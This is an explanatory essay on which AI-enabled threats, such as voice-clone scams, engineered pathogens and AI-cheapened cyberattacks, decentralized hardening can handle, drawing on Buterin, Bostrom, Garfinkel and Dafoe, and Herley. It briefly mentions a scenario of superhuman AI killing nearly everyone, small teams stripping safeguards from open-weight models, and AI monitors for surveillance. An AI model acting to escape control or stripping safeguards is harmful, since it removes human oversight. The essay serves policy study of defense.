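# Which AI-enabled threats can be handled by decentralized defense, and which cannot

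## What decentralized hardening means and four questions to ask of each threat

Decentralized hardening is defense by many separate parties, each of which makes its own people, machines or premises harder to harm. For example, a family might agree on a secret password for phone calls, or a hospital might keep offline copies of its records. The alternative is central coordination, in which one authority, or a few acting together, takes action that binds others. A government might, for instance, control who may use a dangerous AI system. As AI makes some attacks cheaper and puts others within reach of more people, technologists and policy researchers have argued over how far hardening can go without central coordination, which depends heavily on the threat.

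A swindler uses AI to clone a daughter's voice from recordings, then calls her father and says in that voice that she has had an accident and needs money within the hour. The father can defeat the attack by hanging up and calling her usual number. If he pays instead, he loses some money, which his bank may refund, and his neighbors are in no more danger than before. If nine in ten households learn to call back, losses should fall by about nine tenths, unless swindlers find a new trick or call more people.

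Now suppose someone uses AI to help engineer an airborne virus. A careful family can filter the air at home and wear masks outside, but neighbors who take no precautions can still catch the virus and spread it. It may cross several borders before doctors notice it. A bank can refund stolen money, but deaths can't be reversed. If nine households in ten take precautions, the outbreak may die out, but a contagious enough virus will keep spreading and infect some of the people who were careful. Ordinary people protect themselves in both cases, but the consequences differ when one person's protection fails.

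### Defensive accelerationism

Much of the recent argument for hardening goes back to *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum. Buterin was responding both to "effective accelerationists", who want to speed up nearly every kind of technology, and to people who would handle the dangers of AI by giving one trusted body the power to build it. He proposed instead to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, preferably without relying on a large central actor. He called this program d/acc, for defensive acceleration, but the "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and "differential". The last refers to differential technology development, an older idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

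d/acc rests on the idea of an offense-defense balance, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in a given domain. When the balance shifts toward defense, an attack takes more resources or achieves less. AI can shift it either way, sometimes with a single tool. For example, a program that finds software flaws helps both the company that wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to exploit them. Buterin is optimistic about software. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone, he grants that attackers would find many flaws if they alone had an excellent flaw-finder. Once everyone has one, he expects developers to run it on their own code before release. The outlook is worse in biology, where the report cites a study that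 finds offense already ahead, and AI may be widening the gap. Whether AI favors defense therefore has to be assessed separately for each field.

Buterin divides defense into four fields, two physical and two informational. In large-scale physical defense, he cares less about weapons, which can change hands and be used for other purposes, than about infrastructure that keeps working when supply lines break, such as home solar power or satellite internet. Small-scale physical defense protects against disease through cleaner indoor air, early detection, and vaccines that local facilities can make. The two informational fields differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where agreement is easy, such as computer break-ins, and its tools include browsers that isolate websites from a user's files and secure chips in phones. Info defense covers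 cases where agreement is harder, such as misinformation. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network Twitter (now X) that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

In 2023, Buterin treated scams as an intermediate case, less subjective than a political controversy but more subjective than a break-in. This affects hardening because he considers info defense "inherently more collective" than cyber defense, and a person checking whether an offer is a fraud has to draw on the knowledge of a large group.

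His historical argument is that people who are easy to defend tend to govern themselves well. His examples are Switzerland, where mountains protected a decentralized democracy, and the open Eurasian steppe, which produced conquerors. A few chosen cases cannot establish a rule, and defensive advantages can be lost. The summary of a 2024 podcast interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, describes the Mohists of ancient China, who helped cities build better walls until siege technology overcame them.

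### Why Buterin distrusts the center, and what he concedes

Buterin gives several partly independent reasons for avoiding central control. He complains that too many plans for saving the world involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. His example in 2023 was the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose five members tried to dismiss its chief executive without explaining why. He also fears that AI will remove a limit on tyranny. Rulers used to lack the attention to watch everyone, but AI could interpret surveillance data for them.

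In the follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025), he adds that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He writes that governments funded risky virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease is airborne. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt them from safety rules. In the interview, he said that citizens might accept their own government as the world's AI authority, but probably not a major government picked at random. Any apparatus strong enough to stop a profitable technology would also attract people who want to use that power to stop other things.

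He also cites nine small polls he ran on three online platforms. In all nine, most respondents would rather delay advanced AI by a decade than let any single company, government or international body monopolize it, and in seven the margin was at least two to one. The people who answer his polls are a poor sample of the public, so the results are weak evidence of what voters want.

Some of Buterin's own success stories complicate the case for decentralized defense. He notes that the ozone layer is recovering because of the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement and therefore an example of central coordination. Societies could also endure smog and ozone loss for decades while they worked on a repair, so we can learn little from these examples about harms that don't allow that much time.

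The criticism that moved him most came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if powerful AI is only a few years off, there is no time to build all these defenses, and someone has to slow the dangerous developments too. In *d/acc* he therefore asked which regulation he would accept if the risk were high and the time short. He prefers liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, and would place it on users of AI because they decide what the system does. Some users are too poor or too anonymous to be made to pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend it to the firms that offer AI as a service and to those that build it. He also thinks liability is under-explored for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do great harm. It would give every owner of a vulnerable machine a reason to secure it.

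If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a chip that lets it run only if three signatures arrive each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would apply to every machine, so the bodies could authorize all of them or none, and no army could get its own exemption. He calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps, because he expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop about five years later.

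So the leading advocate of decentralized defense also accepts courts and a highly centralized measure, a weekly signature on which the world's AI hardware would depend. He has continued to combine the two approaches. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in December 2026 on his new essay, which opposes letting one supposedly safe company gain a decisive lead. The article listed distributed defenses, open access to models and international oversight among his remedies.

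Buterin also writes in *My response to AI 2027* that distributed defense is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else roughly keeps up. Even without such a lead, he says, local authorities must run their own physical security, the attacker must be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and people must still want to defend themselves. He proposes that each person have their own AI analyst to help them resist a superhuman persuader. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, challenged him to write out a full scenario in which this works and predicted that he would have trouble explaining how those analysts get built. The challenge is fair, because a defense that depends on tools from the strongest AI developers inherits any problems with those developers.

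### Societal adaptation: avoid, defend, remedy

AI governance researchers have more neutral terms for much of this. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing harm. Capability-modifying measures change which AI systems exist and who can get them. Adaptation changes the rest of society so that the existing systems and their users cause less harm. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building flood defenses.

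Their main reason for wanting more adaptation is that control over capabilities weakens over time. Training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By a later count, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 took. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker cannot monitor or withdraw it, and small teams can strip its safeguards.

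Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps by which AI leads to harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can act at each of the last three steps. Their example is a criminal who uses spear phishing, a deceptive message tailored to one person, to steal a company's secrets.

- To avoid the dangerous use, the company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can make punishment likely.
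- To defend once the messages arrive, the company can train its staff, flag suspicious mail and let very few people open the most sensitive files.
- To remedy the damage after a theft, it can have planted false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer of the secrets is misled.

For a scam that takes money, Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests insurance or compensation as the remedy. Punishment and remedies are much less useful against the engineered virus. Buterin points out that a released virus, unlike a nuclear missile, need not reveal who sent it, which weakens the threat of punishment. Remedies also come too late for the people it kills. Defense therefore depends almost entirely on preventing the release by other means and protecting people from infection.

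Adaptation is broader than decentralized hardening. The measures Bernardi and colleagues list include criminal laws against election interference and, in extreme cases, a rerun of the election, which only a state can order. They present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI capabilities and worry that readers will take it for a substitute. Bengio and colleagues have so far found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harm, and their examples come from threats that did not involve AI.

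### Four questions

The phone scam and the virus differ mostly in how much one successful attack matters. The offense-defense balance doesn't measure this, only how hard an attack is. Four properties of a threat describe the difference.

Locality is the degree to which the harm from a successful attack stays with its target. A burglar who picks the lock on one apartment leaves the other apartments untouched, but a fire in one kitchen can destroy the whole building.

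When locality is low, one failure can harm everyone, so hardening has to succeed everywhere. If a hundred laboratories store the same deadly virus, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of keeping it secure through the year, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A leak somewhere is therefore more likely than not. Even if every laboratory reached 99.9 percent, the chance of a leak would still be almost 10 percent. By contrast, if a hundred households each have a 99 percent chance of resisting a swindler, on average one household loses its money.

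Reversibility is how far anyone can undo a harm or compensate for it. A bank can reverse a mistaken card payment within days, but if a house fire destroys the only photographs of a grandmother, nobody can restore them. When harms are reversible, defenders can also learn from their failures, which is how most security improves.

Speed of spread is how fast harm reaches further targets compared with how fast defenders respond. Head lice pass from child to child over days, so a letter from the school can usually reach all parents before the lice spread much further. Even a slow-spreading disease can outpace doctors if it shows no symptoms for weeks. This question matters most for self-replicating threats, such as viruses and computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), because every victim becomes a source of new attacks.

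Maximum scale is the worst harm that a single successful attack could plausibly cause. A pickpocket can take only what is in the victim's pocket. Pickpockets may steal a great deal in a year, but each theft is limited, and a city's residents can change their habits between thefts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the opposite extreme, a "vulnerable world" in which some technology makes mass destruction easy.

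The four answers have to be considered together. Lice are hard to contain, but schools manage them without a national authority because they are slow and curable. If a threat is hard to contain, irreversible, fast and large in scale, hardening has to work without a single failure.

### Four grades of coordination

The labels "decentralized" and "central" are also too coarse, because most real defenses fall somewhere between a family password and a world government. Four grades, ordered from least to most coordination, are more useful.

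| Grade | Against a cloned-voice scam | Against an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Each target alone | A family calls back before paying | A household filters its air |
| Private intermediaries, such as banks and mail providers | A bank holds an unusual transfer | A company that makes DNA to order chooses to check orders for dangerous sequences |
| A public rule that makes intermediaries defend | A law obliges banks to refund victims | A law obliges every such company to check |
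| Direct control of AI capabilities | A state restricts voice-cloning models | A state restricts models that could help design a pathogen |

Many defenses that look like the work of individuals depend on one of the middle grades. For example, anyone can in principle run a mail server, but *My techno-optimism* acknowledges that the fight against spam has left email in the hands of a few large providers and made it very hard to start a new one. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask keeps users off known scam sites by checking a list. Road safety is similar. Deaths in car accidents began to fall around 1970 even though traffic kept growing, and Bernardi credits seat belts, airbags, and police-enforced speed limits.

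Buterin sees reliance on intermediaries as a drawback, since whoever runs a choke point can also use it to gather information or shut people out. Avoiding choke points also takes coordination. The share of Ethereum's network running its dominant software fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, which he attributes to deliberate coordination rather than an automatic market process.

Public rules have a role because the benefits of resilience spread across society, so each party that would have to pay for it tends to invest too little, as Bengio and colleagues describe. A bank that bears none of its customers' fraud losses has little motive to prevent them. Liability and insurance can change that motive, as would Buterin's proposed liability for owners of hacked machines.

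The grades therefore separate the hope that society can do without any binding rules from the hope that it can do without controlling who may use powerful AI. A defense that works only because the law makes banks refund victims is evidence against the first hope. It is compatible with the second, because a refund law leaves everyone free to run a voice-cloning model at home.

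## Typologies of how easily a technology can cause mass harm

A refund law can deal with cloned-voice scams without restricting the voice-cloning models, because each scam does limited damage. Several writers have tried to describe in general terms when a technology becomes too dangerous for that approach. The best-known attempt is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### Easy nukes

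Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom changes one fact of physics to show what a black ball might look like. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

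Bostrom then considers possible responses. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. The police could seize glass and batteries but would never find them all. Some people would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happens. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant police raids. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

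No household or city could protect itself against such a weapon. Bostrom writes, however, that a vulnerability closes once some technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the weapon from doing unacceptable damage. If no such technology is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. The hypothesis is therefore partly a claim about which defenses are possible.

### The default condition and four types of vulnerability

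The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present world order, and it has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** No state can watch its people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
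- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their vital security is at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify harms bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

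Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation |
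| 2b | Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, so that normal use ends in disaster | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into exotic matter |

Type 0 requires no bad intentions. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They were right, but Bostrom uses Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, to illustrate how such a calculation could be wrong. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

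Fraud, computer worms and engineered pandemics can all be the work of individuals or small groups, so Type 1 matters most for decentralized hardening. A technology falls into Type 1 based on how easy it is to use and how destructive each use is, and more of one makes up for less of the other. Bostrom imagines a "moderately easy" nuclear bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build and destroys part of a city. Most cities would probably survive that. If the same effort could produce a germ that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

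Reaching Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's roughly 8 billion people would take 1.2 billion deaths, either from one attack or from 1,200 attacks that each kill a million. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people. A weapon that kills a million people per attack would therefore be enough if any of them could make it alone, even if they did not cooperate or know of one another.

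Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be destroyers would help much. He guesses that halving it would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. If the required number could equally well fall anywhere across a range of three to six powers of ten, halving the attackers lowers their number by only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 5 to 10 percent of the range. Blocking half of all attacks would achieve no more than that. On the same assumption, a defense that blocks 99 percent of attacks is equivalent to lowering the number of attackers by two powers of ten, or between a third and two thirds of the range.

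### Why stopping 99 percent can be enough or far too little

Suppose scammers attempt a million scams a year worth $5,000 each, and defenses stop 99 percent of them. Ten thousand scams succeed and the victims lose $50 million. In a country of 300 million people, that comes to about 17 cents per person, which banks or the state could refund. If each scam succeeds or fails independently, the loss is also predictable, falling between about $49 million and $51 million in roughly 95 years out of 100.

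Suppose that 100 groups each make one attempt to cause a catastrophe, and that defenses again stop each attempt with 99 percent probability. As in the example of the hundred laboratories that store a deadly virus, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Far fewer attacks succeed than in the scam example, but a single success would cause a catastrophe.

To bring that chance down to 1 percent, defenses would have to stop each attempt with 99.99 percent probability, or 99.999 percent if there were a thousand attempts. The alternative is to reduce the number of attempts by controlling who may use a dangerous capability. With 10 attempts instead of 100, the original 99 percent defense leaves a chance of just under 10 percent, about the same as a 99.9 percent defense against all 100. For catastrophic harms, a society may need both these controls and hardening,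 which lowers the success rate of each attempt.

The 63 percent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones seldom are. If all 100 groups use the same method, and there is a 1 percent chance that the defense has a flaw that lets this method through, then either all of them succeed or none do, and the chance of a catastrophe is only 1 percent. For the scams, a shared flaw makes matters worse. The average loss is still $50 million, but it now comes from a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion at once, which is much harder for banks to absorb.

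In an intermediate case, the defense is equally likely to stop every attempt or only 98 percent of them, and nobody knows which. It still stops 99 percent on average, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 43 percent. Attackers may also learn from failures. If their success rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent after the first 50 attempts, the chance rises from 63 to 78 percent. Defenders can learn too, and a failed attempt may lead the police to the other groups. The 63 percent is therefore an illustration, and an actual estimate would need evidence on how similar the attempts are and how they affect one another.

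### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous inventions relative to protective ones is worthwhile and may buy time, but it cannot solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage once all the relevant technology is mature. Secrecy fails when others rediscover the idea. Controlling materials works only if they are scarce, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

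The two remaining general remedies are preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would let states intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to human officers. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 percent of world economic output. Global governance would handle Type 2a, where states themselves are the danger. Type 1 may need it too, since a single state that refused to police its people could shelter someone who kills billions elsewhere.

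Bostrom warns against waiting until the danger is visible to build a surveillance system. Building one would take years, while a blogger might explain how to turn a laboratory result into a weapon within a week of its publication. Governments could therefore build the system early and leave it mostly unused, although he admits that this too makes oppression more likely. He also acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He presents the danger of black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, as one reason in favor of both surveillance and world government, but does not judge whether either would be desirable overall.

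Bostrom also lists more modest measures, including background checks in laboratories, limiting made-to-order DNA to a few closely monitored companies, better outbreak monitoring and air filters. Most of these are rules for intermediaries or forms of hardening. He thinks they would protect against only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

AI has since made the Panopticon more practical. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a large drop in the cost and labor of mass surveillance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that better surveillance could help stop bioterrorists but could also help a regime entrench itself for an extremely long time.

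### Which steps the critics dispute

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about an early version of the paper, accepts the concepts but disputes how people use them. Many in the technology world were saying that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs or hacking, but Hanson had seen no data series showing this for any such harm. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality that rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

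This is a good objection to the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, which doesn't depend on a trend. In his easy-nukes scenario, a chart of the damage done by lone attackers would have been flat until someone published the recipe.

Hanson also objects to basing policy on extreme scenarios, because he thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less. Bostrom said little about the downsides of governance because they were already well known, but Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look for new dangers too. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he names some, including a world government that decays, one that forbids the settlement of space, and one that is competent but has bad values.

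Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, takes the hypothesis more seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable ways to cause catastrophe. He calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis and thinks many people in technology assume it without argument. To show that surprising recipes are at least conceivable, he describes a planet with sand made of magnesium grains and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire until a chemist learned how to start one that would spread through the sand across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

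Nielsen doubts Bostrom's claim that ubiquitous surveillance is the only solution, though he does not say what the others are. Bostrom thinks careful design might make a surveillance system fairly resistant to abuse. Nielsen wants stronger protection and proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans under very strong guarantees for ordinary liberties. He has no design for it yet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests one possible component, AI monitors whose memories are wiped afterward. Nielsen adds that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to get markets to favor protective technology, and he suggests a tax on dangerous AI.

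Nielsen's most useful point for hardening is that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire does less damage in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. Whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can respond to it.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, questions Bostrom's urn metaphor and proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that societies can find the black balls and avoid drawing them. Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy the world. If so, a surveillance state could produce more of the attackers it is meant to catch. But Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would remove at most a tenth of Type 1 risk, which limits how much this argument matters.

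The disagreement that matters most for decentralized defense took place on the Effective Altruism Forum. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* proposes cheap vaccines and protective equipment as a substitute for surveillance, even against an engineered virus that could kill billions. Commenters replied that a Type 1 technology by definition devastates civilization by default, so anything that masks could stop would not be Type 1. They are right about the definition, but deciding whether a particular virus is Type 1 still requires finding out how well vaccines and masks work against it, what they cost, and how many people would use them.

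One commenter pointed out that a weapon may need to be used only once, in one place, while protection may be needed everywhere all the time, so inventing both at once does not make anyone safe. Bostrom's typology shows which facts matter, such as the number of willing attackers, the difficulty of an attack and the cost of protection, but the facts themselves have to come from experiments and records. As Nielsen says, nobody can test the hypothesis as a whole in the usual way, because it concerns all possible technologies.

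### How offense and defense change with investment

Other researchers classify threats by the balance between offense and defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the term, including relative cost, extent of damage and difficulty, and concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) ask the narrower question of what happens to the balance when both sides invest more.

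Imagine a country that builds a wall along half of its border. Invaders simply go around it. If the country spends twice as much and finishes the wall, its defense becomes much more than twice as effective. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of "zero-days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has N flaws, the attacker spends enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find and repair D. If their searches are independent and neither number exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is

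A × (N − D) / N

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term "offensive-then-defensive scaling" for cases where extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, if a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten.

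They give four conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully protecting any one point must make attacks there fail. With enough investment, the defender must be able to protect every point. At some lower level of investment, attackers must be able to find gaps. Finally, the overall attack must fail if it fails at every point, and do real damage if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defense probably fails to meet the condition that the defender can eventually protect every point. If each interceptor stops 90 percent of the missiles it meets and both sides double their numbers, twice as many missiles get through. If a defender tried to fill the sky with interceptors, they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think later investment in drone swarms might favor the defender, since drones can hover and coordinate.

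In the model of software flaws, even a defender who has found nine of the ten flaws remains exposed. If the attacker has also found nine, there is a 90 percent chance that they include the one the defender missed. That risk may be tolerable for fraud or theft, but not if a single flaw were enough for a catastrophe. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, whereas in practice defenders must find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Automated tools could help if they lead both sides to the same flaws, because the attacker would then find fewer that the defender has missed.

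Later work disputes how far the pattern holds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the pattern assumes defenders invest, which leading technology companies do but many other organizations may not. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which the attacker's AI can also erode the value of the defender's AI. An extra unit of spending may help the defender more than the attacker at first, but that advantage can shrink as the defender builds up more AI for the attacker to erode. This is nearly the reverse of offensive-then-defensive scaling, but it concerns only the next unit of spending, so the defender may still become safer overall.

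Defenders also have an easier task when attackers want money. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models attackers who at first match a rising defense budget, then cut back, and finally give up when the defense reaches a "Price of Deterrence". A phone scammer whose calls stop making money will look for other work. People in the apocalyptic residual don't make that calculation and will not give up, so defenses against them have to keep working.

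Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and pathogens for future work, but the two seem very different when judged by their four conditions. A company can never keep all its staff alert all the time, so some phishing will always succeed, but each deceived person does limited damage if the company restricts what any one account can reach. Against pathogens, even strong protection at each point may be hard to achieve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A pathogen that gets through a gap also spreads to other people, so the damage depends on its reproduction number, the average number of people each victim infects.

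## What a targeted attack costs when AI does the work

A company that cannot keep all its staff alert to deceptive messages may still go years without a serious break-in, because an attack would cost the attacker more than it would earn. Many organizations depend on this without knowing it. AI can put them in danger by lowering the cost of an attack, even if their defenses stay as good as before.

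### Why most people escape attack

Textbooks on computer security often assume an attacker who will try everything, so that a single gap is fatal. Before AI could do an intruder's work, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that not everyone can face such an attacker. With two billion people online, even two million criminals would each have a thousand potential victims. Most users also ignore most security advice without being regularly harmed, which the assumption can't explain.

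Herley explains it by supposing that criminals want to make money. An attack is then worthwhile only if the average gain, counting failures as well as successes, exceeds the cost. If p is the chance of success, G the gain from a success and c the cost of trying one target, the criminal goes ahead when

p × G > c, or equivalently G > c / p

Sending the same fraudulent message to two million people costs little more than sending it to one million, but researching each victim separately costs twice as much for twice as many victims. Mass attacks reach nearly everyone, but there are few kinds of them, and they are so conspicuous that defenders soon respond. Researching victims individually is profitable only when the targets are unusually valuable, as Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), so most people never encounter most attacks.

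*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally open its owner's bank account because people use such names as passwords. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth if a person had to do the searching, but an AI system that reads public posts might do it for pennies a name.

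### How cheap labor lowers the threshold

Suppose a criminal spends $500 on skilled labor for each company attacked, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. Each success then costs $10,000 on average, so only companies that would yield more than that are worth attacking. If AI does the same work for $1, the threshold falls to $20, and almost any business with a bank account becomes worth attacking.

Suppose companies improve their security and halve the success rate to 2.5 percent. If an attempt costs $500, the payoff an attacker needs to break even rises from $10,000 to $20,000, and companies that would yield an amount in that range are no longer worth attacking. If an attempt costs $1, the threshold rises only from $20 to $40, which protects almost no one. To bring it back to $10,000, companies would have to cut the success rate to one in 10,000.

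Hardening also makes more attempts fail, and this benefit remains when labor is cheap. A criminal who tries 1,000 companies now gets into 25 instead of 50, and can make up the difference by trying another 1,000 for only $1 each. But once no untried targets remain, halving the success rate halves the number of break-ins, as it does when households learn to call back before sending money. Cheap attacks thus remove the protection that weak targets got from not being worth the effort, and leave them with only their own defenses.

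These figures assume that labor is the only cost, but Herley also includes the cost of finding suitable victims and of turning access into money. Finding victims can be harder than breaking in. If one company in 10,000 would yield a profit, a criminal who needs one success in 20 attempts must find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among the profitable companies as among the others. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

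Cheap attempts remove most of this difficulty. Suppose one company in 10,000 yields $10,000 when attacked and the rest yield nothing. If each attempt costs $1, a criminal who attacks 10,000 companies at random spends $10,000 and succeeds once on average, and so breaks even. Any information that even slightly improves the choice of targets then makes the attacks profitable.

Turning access into money is a more stubborn obstacle. A stolen bank password isn't worth much by itself, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them. Thieves therefore need accomplices who receive the money and pass it on in a form that nobody can recall, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. If this costs m for each success, the condition becomes

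G > m + c / p

If cashing out costs the thief $300 (m), cheap AI labor lowers the threshold from $10,300 to $320. Victims who halve the success rate then raise the threshold to only $340, while banks that double the cost of cashing out raise it to $620. When labor is cheap, banks may therefore deter more thieves than victims can. This works less well against extortion, because the victim pays the criminal directly, often in cryptocurrency.

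### Many victims at once

Both money and labor have limited attacks. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that there were more vulnerable companies than trained people to attack them, partly because the same skills earn a good legal salary. Some capable people also feared arrest. AI supplies the missing labor, which exposes what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge" organizations, which have invested little in security because nobody seemed to be targeting them.

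There are many such organizations. In a British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release, 40 percent used two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year. Companies tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack. Learning this way is reasonable if attacks are rare and the damage is repairable, but it fails if criminals reach thousands of companies before most of them have learned anything.

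Simultaneous attacks also overwhelm the people who help victims recover. A response firm that can work on ten cases at a time, each taking a week, could easily handle 40 break-ins spread over a year. If one campaign breaks into 40 clients in a single night, 30 of them have to wait at least a week, and the last ten wait three weeks. Correlated losses, which hit many targets at once from one cause, are therefore worse than the same number of separate losses. Extortionists can make the delay more harmful by setting short deadlines. In a case that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, reported in August 2025, ransom notes gave victims 48 to 72 hours.

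### Defenders' labor becomes cheaper too

Defenders also use AI. Google used it to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and repaired the flaw before the affected version reached users. Murphy and Stone expect well-equipped companies to keep benefiting in this way. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyze the large amount of data left by a hacking campaign.

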